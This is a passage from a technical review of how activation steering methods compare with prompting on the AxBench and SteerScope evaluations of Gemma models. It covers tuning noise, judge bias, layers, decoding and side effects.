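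Their own experiment suggests that the tuning isn't why SAEs scored badly. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths, using 15 instructions at a time to choose a strength and five to test it. Random features with Neuronpedia labels still scored about as badly as in AxBench.

Five responses give little evidence for choosing among 14 factors, as a calculated example shows. Suppose that for some concept one factor gives a usable response 50% of the time, four others each do so 30% of the time, and the remaining nine never do. Assume also that all usable responses score the same and that each response succeeds or fails independently.

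| Practice instructions | Chance of choosing the best factor | Average success on new instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 47% | 39% |
| 20 | 75% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

With five practice instructions, the best factor is chosen less than half the time. The chosen factor would appear to succeed 61% of the time on the practice instructions, so Wu and colleagues were right to test it on different ones.

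In this example, poor choices lower steering's score by about a fifth. If ReFT-r1 lost that much on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, perfect tuning would raise its score from 0.630 to about 0.80, still well below prompting's 1.075. The actual loss may be smaller, because all 14 factors are tested on the same five instructions, which makes the comparison between them more reliable than in the example.

Noisy tuning is still far better than none, since a factor picked at random from the 14 would succeed only 12% of the time. Prompting could be tuned the same way if gpt-4o-mini wrote several prompts per concept and the judge picked one after a practice round. If five prompts had the same success rates as the five working factors, a random pick would succeed 34% of the time and the judge's pick 39%. AxBench doesn't tune prompts this way, so its prompting score may be a little too low.

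Yang and colleagues avoid most of the noise by choosing a single factor per method, based on its average over all concepts. This factor can't adapt to individual concepts, but steering doesn't seem to score much worse with it. On 50 text concepts with Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, ReFT-r1 scored 0.58 above the unsteered model and DiffMean 0.35. In AxBench, which chose a factor for each concept, the two methods had overall scores of 0.630 and 0.322. The experiments differ in other ways, but there is no sign that choosing a factor for each concept gave steering a large advantage.

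The range of factors tested can matter too. For a linear probe, which uses the direction that a classifier learned, the best factor on the 9B model was 5, the largest value Yang and colleagues tried. A wider range might have raised the probe's score.

### How the prompt is written

The template that Wu and colleagues give gpt-4o-mini asks for a prompt that makes the model refer to the concept even where it "seems out of context". This suits the scoring, because a response without the concept gets a 0. A prompt that asked for the concept only where it fit would probably score worse.

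The template also lets gpt-4o-mini add examples. The prompt it wrote for "positive sentiments" suggests that an answer to a question about work could discuss the pleasures of teamwork. Such examples give a small model something more concrete to imitate than an abstract label.

Comparing the engineered prompt with a fixed sentence shows how much the engineering contributes, and Yang and colleagues tested both. Their simple prompt instructs the model to answer with content related to the label, even if this "does not make sense". They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the engineered prompt from AxBench's template. The table gives the changes from the unsteered model for 50 text concepts and English instructions, with ReFT-r1 at layer 20 for comparison.

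| Model and method | Gain in concept score | Loss in instruct score | Loss in fluency score | Gain in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, engineered prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B, simple prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B, ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 9B, engineered prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, simple prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
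| 9B, ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the 2B model, the simple prompt scores 0.24 less than the engineered one. That is about 60% of the engineered prompt's lead over ReFT-r1, so good prompt writing accounts for much of that lead. On the 9B model, the difference is only 0.04, about a tenth of the lead. In another run, where the models always chose the most probable next token, the two prompts scored 0.79 and 0.62 on the smaller model and tied at 1.06 on the larger one.

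The larger model apparently takes the simple prompt too literally. It writes more about the concept than it does with the engineered prompt but strays further from the question, and the two effects nearly cancel in the overall score. Yang and colleagues' judge doesn't score how naturally the concept fits, so the simple prompt might do worse under AxBench's own rubric.

The engineered prompt is a fair baseline, since anyone can have a language model write one for a fraction of a cent.

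### Words shared by the label, the prompt and the judge

A judge that looks for the words in a concept's label would favor prompting. The steering prompt repeats those words, whereas gpt-4o-mini was instructed to avoid them when it wrote the training examples. For the label "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the prompt includes the instruction to "highlight positive sentiments and describe enjoyable experiences".

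For the concept "References to rental services and associated equipment", a prompted model might write "rental services", while a training example might describe someone who borrows a cement mixer for the weekend and pays by the day.

The instruction is especially awkward for labels about particular words. An example for "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" that avoids "root" must use "radical" or a symbol instead. ReFT-r1 could then learn to avoid the word that the judge is most likely to accept.

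The evidence for such an effect is weak. In the printed responses about natural selection, the prompted one contains none of the label's main words, while the SAE's mentions "positive energy" and ReFT-r1's calls the scene an "experience", but all three scored 1 for the concept. ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA all learned from word-avoiding examples. Yet in Yang and colleagues' results, ReFT-r1 gained more on the concept score than the engineered prompt did on the 9B model, much as LoReFT and LoRA did on the 2B model. But ReFT-r1 also lost far more relevance, so the concept may have been too prominent for any judge to miss.

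None of these studies gave the judge a paraphrased label, so this effect is possible but untested. Testing it would not require new responses, because the judge could rate the existing ones again with a label such as "hiring things, and the gear that people hire". If prompted responses then lost more concept points than steered ones, that would mean shared wording had helped prompting. Each label would need several paraphrases, because a single one might change the meaning, especially if the label is vague.

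### Training data and settings

Prompting needs only the label, while the trained methods depend on their examples. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples for ten concepts and found that its performance levels off beyond a certain number, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its score. But it does worse with much less data. When Yang and colleagues used 24 examples per concept, it gained only 0.10 on the 2B model and 0.23 on the 9B model.

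The kind of examples could matter as well, since AxBench's texts with and without the concept also differ in subject and style. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write both texts of each pair in answer to the same instruction. DiffMean's gains of 0.22 on the 2B model and 0.35 on the 9B model are only slightly above its AxBench scores of 0.178 and 0.322 at the same layer, so cleaner pairs evidently don't make it competitive with prompting.

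The way Wu and colleagues chose training settings, such as the learning rate, probably held steering back. For methods that can both detect and steer, they chose the settings that gave the best detection on ten concepts, citing limited computing resources. But detection is a poor guide to steering; the linear probe averaged 0.940 on detection and only 0.098 on steering. Apart from noise, choosing the settings for steering could hardly have lowered the average steering score and might have raised it considerably.

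The results for the supervised steering vector (SSV) show how widely such scores can vary between studies. SSV scored 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20 in AxBench, but Yang and colleagues report a gain of 0.36 for the same model and layer. Both studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the examples or implementation details. SSV did badly on the 9B model in both studies.

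### Layers and SAE variants

Wu and colleagues fixed two layers per model in advance, and ReFT-r1, DiffMean and the SAE all did better at the earlier one. If we keep only the earlier layer of each model, ReFT-r1's average rises from 0.543 to 0.632, and prompting's lead over it shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.25. Even earlier layers might work better.

Restricting steering to one layer is itself a handicap, since a prompt can influence the computation at every layer. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which varies the steering strength from token to token. The version that steers all layers gained 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.32 and 0.93 for the version that steers only layer 20. AxBench's fine-tuning baselines LoRA and LoReFT were also less restricted, since each made changes at four layers.

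Several choices concern only the SAEs. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version that they steered. This mismatch did not obviously hurt the SAEs. Their steering score averaged 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, where the SAEs matched the steered model, and they detected concepts better on the 2B model. But the concepts and SAE sizes differ between the two models, so the comparison could still hide a small loss in performance.

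Instead of adding a multiple of the feature's direction, Anthropic's researchers usually clamp the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value. If the feature's current activation is *z* and the target is *a*, clamping replaces *h* with

*h* + (*a* − *z*)*w*

so the push is smaller where the feature is already active. In AxBench, clamping averaged 0.088 and addition 0.165, so the choice of addition favored the SAE. Clamping can work with better features, however. Jørgensen and Hansen used it for the relabelled features that scored close to LoRA.

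They also used SAEs with only about ten active features per token, far fewer than the SAEs with Neuronpedia labels have. They found little difference in steering between sparser and denser SAEs, so the higher density of AxBench's SAEs is unlikely to have caused the low scores.

### Decoding

Wu and colleagues apply no penalty for repeated tokens because ordinary users don't. That is true of people who type prompts into a chatbot, but anyone who can edit a model's activations can also change its decoding settings. A fair comparison could let each method use the settings that suit it best.

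A repetition penalty might not help steering. Wu and colleagues observed that decoding choices could raise or lower the scores, and that repetition penalties made the text less predictable. A penalty might break a loop, but it might also stop the model from returning to the concept.

Yang and colleagues' run that always chose the most probable next token gives some idea of the effect of temperature. That run also used fewer training examples, but neither the SAE nor the engineered prompt depends on them, so both can be compared across runs. The SAE gained 0.03 on the 2B model and 0.07 on the 9B model, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 under sampling. The engineered prompt gained 0.79 and 1.06, compared with 0.84 and 1.03. The two runs used different instructions, so small differences mean little, but the SAE's gain clearly remained small without random sampling.

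## Does prompting still lead when the methods or the scoring change?

If AxBench's scoring keeps steering behind prompting, better steering methods should have trouble catching up under that scoring, and a different score should shrink the gap. Researchers have tested both predictions. Wu and colleagues left open whether better methods could catch up. They concluded that steering was "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning, but also that it "has not yet exhausted its potential".

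### Newer methods under the old scoring

Four newer methods have AxBench scores at layer 20 of both Gemma models.

RePS (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*) keeps the ordinary steering vector but trains it on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training aims to make the response with the concept more probable than the other when the vector is added, and less probable when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. An earlier method used similar pairs but kept the steered model close to its usual behavior. RePS drops that constraint because a model would rarely mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming without a strong push. The same training also works for LoReFT.

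*HyperSteer* (2025) describes a single network that produces steering vectors for many concepts. The network takes a written request for the concept and the model's activations on the instruction, so the vector can vary with the instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte call their method prompt steering replacement (PSR), because they train it to reproduce the change that a steering prompt makes to the activations. At each token it replaces *h* with

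*h* + αλ*w*, where λ = max(0, *u*·*h* + *b*)

The vector *u* and the number *b*, which are learned along with *w*, let the push vary with the current activation, so it can be strong at one word and zero at the next. The best version does this at every layer.

FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also takes the concept in words. It changes the activations in three small steps, each of the form

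*h* → *h* + (*T*/3) × *v*(*h*, *t*, *c*)

Here *v* is the output of a trained network, *t* marks progress through the steps, *c* is the concept label and *T* sets the overall strength. If *v* were constant, the three steps would add up to *h* + *Tv*, which is ordinary steering. The network is much larger than a single vector, with 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model.

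The table gives overall scores. "New concepts" are concepts that were not in a method's training data. ReFT-r1, RePS and PSR need examples of each concept, so they have no scores for new concepts.

| Method | 2B | 9B | 2B, new concepts | 9B, new concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | | |
| RePS, steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | | |
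| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | | |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | | |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

PSR and FLAS beat prompting on both models, so the scoring does not always put prompting ahead of steering. HyperSteer roughly matches prompting on concepts from its training and scores clearly lower on new ones. Its leads of 0.011 and 0.016 on the training concepts are weak evidence that it is better, because prompting's own score seems to vary by about that much between runs. Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown of the ratings gives prompting 0.720 and 1.054, slightly below the published figures.

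The test on new concepts comes closest to the conditions prompting works under, because FLAS then receives only the concept's label. On the 2B model, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS's score runs from 0.968 to 1.060, well above prompting's 0.762. On the 9B model, FLAS leads by only 0.022, and an interval of similar width would include prompting's score. FLAS also overtook prompting on new concepts on the 2B model only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 other concepts.

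Even a plain vector can do much better than the original results suggest. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one to copy the prompt's effect on the 9B model and added it with constant strength at layer 20. It scored 0.903, whereas DiffMean had scored 0.322 with the same form of edit. This closes about three fifths of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting without any change to the scoring. But the same method scored only 0.311 on the 2B model.

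### Where PSR gains its points

Heyman and Vandeputte also report the three ratings separately. The "single vector" in the table below learns from example responses in nearly the same way as ReFT-r1 and has almost identical overall scores. The last column is the ordinary average of the three ratings.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Overall | Ordinary average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
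| 2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 | 1.184 |
| 2B, PSR, all layers | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 | 1.178 |
| 2B, single vector | 0.588 | 1.630 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 1.054 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 | 1.348 |
| 9B, PSR, all layers | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 | 1.347 |
| 9B, single vector | 0.821 | 1.338 | 1.023 | 0.633 | 1.061 |

PSR and prompting are tied on the ordinary average on both models, so PSR's lead comes entirely from the harmonic mean, the part of the scoring that people might expect to hurt steering most. Compared with prompting, PSR gains concept points and loses about as many for relevance and fluency. This raises its harmonic mean because at least 28% of the prompted responses on the 2B model score 0 for the concept, and avoiding a 0 usually raises the harmonic mean more than a drop in relevance from 2 to 1 lowers it.

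Prompted responses average barely more than 1 in the fluency column, so the judge, gpt-4o-mini, probably gives most of them a 1, as it did with the steered responses that Jørgensen and Hansen printed. It is evidently strict about fluency in prompted text as well as steered text.

Bias in the fluency rating also can't explain most of the single vector's low score. On the 9B model, the vector trails prompting by 0.11 on fluency and by 0.42 overall. If the whole fluency difference came from the judge giving steered text a 1 where it deserved a 2, correcting it would raise the overall score by less than 0.06. If the errors were all false zeros, the correction could reach 0.16, still well short of the overall gap. Most of that gap comes from the relevance and concept ratings.

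### What a high score under this judge can prove

Like ReFT-r1 and LoRA, all four newer methods train on examples that gpt-4o-mini wrote, so they learn to produce the qualities that the same model later scores highly. This could have helped the newer methods beat prompting, but it can't be the whole reason, because ReFT-r1 and LoRA trained the same way and still lost to prompting.

Yang and colleagues reran these methods with training responses from DeepSeek-V3.2 instead. On 50 text concepts, PSR at all layers still beat prompting, by 0.10 on the 2B model and 0.15 on the 9B model. The other three newer methods scored lower than PSR.

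| Gain in overall score | 2B | 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| RePS, steering vector | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.85 |

For FLAS, the most likely reason is the training set, which had 500 concepts instead of 16,000. PSR also needs data, and with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it fell about 0.15 behind prompting on both models.

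PSR's success doesn't prove that the judge is fair to steered text in general. Because PSR imitates prompting, its responses may read much like prompted ones. If gpt-4o-mini gives higher scores to predictable text, PSR might avoid a penalty that lowers the scores of DiffMean and the SAEs. A judge could also deduct a little from the score of every steered response and still rank PSR first, if PSR's responses were good enough to make up for the deduction.

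Adjustable strength may also explain how PSR can beat the prompt it imitates. Yang and colleagues got its highest overall scores at factors of 2 and 2.5, which make its steering at least twice as strong as in training. Gemma apparently responds to the steering prompt more weakly than would be ideal for the AxBench score, and raising the strength can make up for that.

### SteerScope adds more side effects

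The second test changes what counts as damage. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, an evaluation that compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures, using the same two Gemma models. One measure is AxBench's concept score, and eleven record side effects. The other three test how well the steering effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

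| What could suffer | Test | Who or what scores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance and fluency | AxBench's two ratings | gpt-4o-mini |
| General knowledge | MMLU | Answer key |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE | Answer key |
| Mathematics | Easiest problems in MATH | Answer key |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | A program |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, two choices | Answer key |
| Social bias (two measures) | BBQ | Answer key |
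| Handling of harmful requests (two measures) | JailbreakBench | Llama-3.1-8B |

For each test, Yang and colleagues steer the model toward a concept and give it the test questions with the steering still on. If the concept is rental services, the model has to solve its mathematics problems while something pushes it toward rental services. They then compare the result with the unsteered model's:

side effect = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

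The range is 2 for the two AxBench ratings and 1 for every other score. The subtraction is reversed where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven results, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

At its best overall score, PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. AxBench detects only part of the damage from steering. In the run on text concepts, PSR lowered relevance by 10% of the scale and fluency by 5% on the 9B model. If these losses were similar across all the concepts, the other nine measures must have fallen by about 13 percentage points on average.

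Yang and colleagues run each method at every steering factor (14 for most methods), not only its best one, and plot the concept gain against the composite side effect. On both models, no activation steering method at any factor expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite side effect.

This result is narrower than "prompting is best", because several steering settings bring in more of the concept than the engineered prompt, with losses elsewhere that some users might accept. But a user can also get more of the concept with a blunter prompt. On the 9B model and text concepts, the simple prompt gained 1.45 on the concept score, slightly more than PSR's 1.41, although it lost more relevance.

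#### Does the result depend on the composite?

Giving all eleven measures the same weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues tested a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than prompting.

| Kind of weighting | No method beat prompting on both, 2B | No method beat prompting on both, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
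| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any weighting equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most weight on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So the result holds for nearly anyone who cares about a broad range of side effects. For someone who cares about only one or two, there is a modest chance that another method is better than prompting on everything they care about. These percentages treat the measured scores as exact, so they ignore the uncertainty from testing a limited sample of concepts.

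The composite can also hide damage, because an improvement on one measure offsets a loss on another. Some weak steering vectors slightly raised the 2B model's MMLU score, and the gain vanished or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. Refusals of harmless requests often fell as the other measures got worse, perhaps because a badly damaged model refuses fewer requests of any kind.

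The multiple-choice tests may slightly favor prompting. Yang and colleagues read the answer from the probabilities of the options, so the model writes no text that a request to mention rental services could disrupt. The mathematics and IFEval questions do require the model to write.

#### What SteerScope can't settle

SteerScope can't independently check the judge because it also uses gpt-4o-mini, with a concept rubric close to AxBench's. If the judge overlooks concepts in steered text, it does so here too. Correcting that error would raise the concept scores on the steering curves and leave the other measures unchanged. This would overturn the main finding only if some steering setting with smaller side effects than prompting then had a higher concept score too. The side-effect results are more reliable because seven of the eleven measures need no judge.

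Yang and colleagues trained the methods in English and then tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. This test again uses gpt-4o-mini, but it shows that some of the steering gains are fragile.

| Share of the English gain that remained | 2B | 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 100% | 95% |
| PSR, all layers | 92% | 96% |
| ReFT-r1 | 66% | 61% |
| DiffMean | 46% | 88% |
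| FLAS | 43% | 70% |

Steering usually still produced the concept when the language changed. ReFT-r1's concept gain on the 2B model barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.32 to 0.56 and its loss of fluency from 0.21 to 0.40. An English-only benchmark does not show these larger losses.

### Other judges and other tasks

A small recreation of Golden Gate Claude steered the open model Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. It used AxBench's three ratings but replaced the judge, gpt-4o-mini, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The concept suits an SAE very well, since the texts that activate the feature are plainly about the tower. At the best strength found, the feature reached an overall score of about 0.45. Clamping worked better than addition, and combining several Eiffel Tower features helped little. A direct request in the prompt still scored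 higher than the best steered version. The test covers only one concept on one model, but neither a vague feature label nor the use of gpt-4o-mini as judge can explain the result.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested personality traits instead of topics. They steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and a language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the trait. They adjusted each method's strength until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared the trait scores without combining them with the coherence ratings.

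| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

PSR at all layers wins on all three models, narrowly on the two Llamas and by 12 points on Qwen. The difference of means is far behind, as in AxBench, although this comparison doesn't use a harmonic mean or a rule about zeros. The comparison is biased toward PSR because Heyman and Vandeputte used the judges to discard unsuccessful responses from the training data. PSR therefore learned only from prompted responses that the judges had approved, while the prompting baseline had no such selection.

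To measure success without a judge, they used formatting instructions from IFEval that a program can check, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in JSON. The prompted model is given the instruction in words, while the steered model has to follow it without seeing it. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed. PSR here is an all-layer version trained to make successful responses more probable, and the difference-of-means method comes from earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues.

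| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Difference of means | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |

Prompting beats the difference of means by at least 27 points on every model. No misjudged concept can have produced that lead, so a large gap between prompting and this kind of steering can arise without a biased judge. PSR is close to prompting on the three smaller models, but on Gemma-2-9B it is 14 points behind and its responses are less coherent.

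Five of the twelve types of formatting instruction need a detail such as the number of sections, which a single steering direction for "several sections" can't supply. Without those five, PSR beats prompting by 5 to 11 points on the three smaller models but still trails by 7 points on Gemma-2-9B. As with the filtered SAE features, PSR's results improve when the test excludes tasks it can't do. Excluding them is fair for someone who only wants lower-case text, but prompting can handle instructions with or without such details.

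Users can combine the two approaches. When Heyman and Vandeputte gave the instruction in the prompt and also applied PSR at one layer, the pass rates on all twelve types rose to between 83% and 93%, well above prompting alone on every model. Coherence fell slightly, most noticeably on Mistral-7B, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### What the AxBench score leaves out

Steering has an adjustable strength, but AxBench gives credit for this only indirectly, through the score at the best steering factor. The concept rating always scores a strong presence of the concept above a faint one, even when a user wants a faint one. It is also too coarse to show whether a small change in the factor makes a small change in the text.

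However, some steering methods can't be controlled reliably by adjusting their strength. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that, on the 9B model, FLAS added steadily more of the concept as its strength rose, while relevance and fluency stayed high. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean collapsed at high strengths. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a strength of 8 worked for the question "Who are you?" but had no obvious effect on a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became gibberish. In such cases, the user can set the strength but doesn't know how much of the concept it will produce.

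Prompting also offers some control, since a user can ask for a passing mention or a whole paragraph. A fair test would set a target, such as one sentence in five about the concept, and measure how close each method comes. Steering could score higher on such a test, although only prompting lets the user state the target directly.

AxBench also has no reward for suppressing a concept. To suppress a concept with a RePS vector, Wu, Yu and colleagues replace *h* with

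*h* − max(0, *h*·*w*) × *w* / |*w*|²

This removes the part of the activation that points along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the activation already points away from the concept, nothing changes. RePS suppressed concepts about as well as the older training objective on the Gemma-2 models and better on the larger Gemma-3 models. But Wu, Yu and colleagues say that prompting is often more effective than steering for suppressing concepts too.

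Other methods show their clearest unscored advantage over prompting when a user's text works against the control. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS resisted such text better than prompting did. *Steerable by Design* reports that a control channel built in during pretraining resisted it better than either prompting or activation steering.
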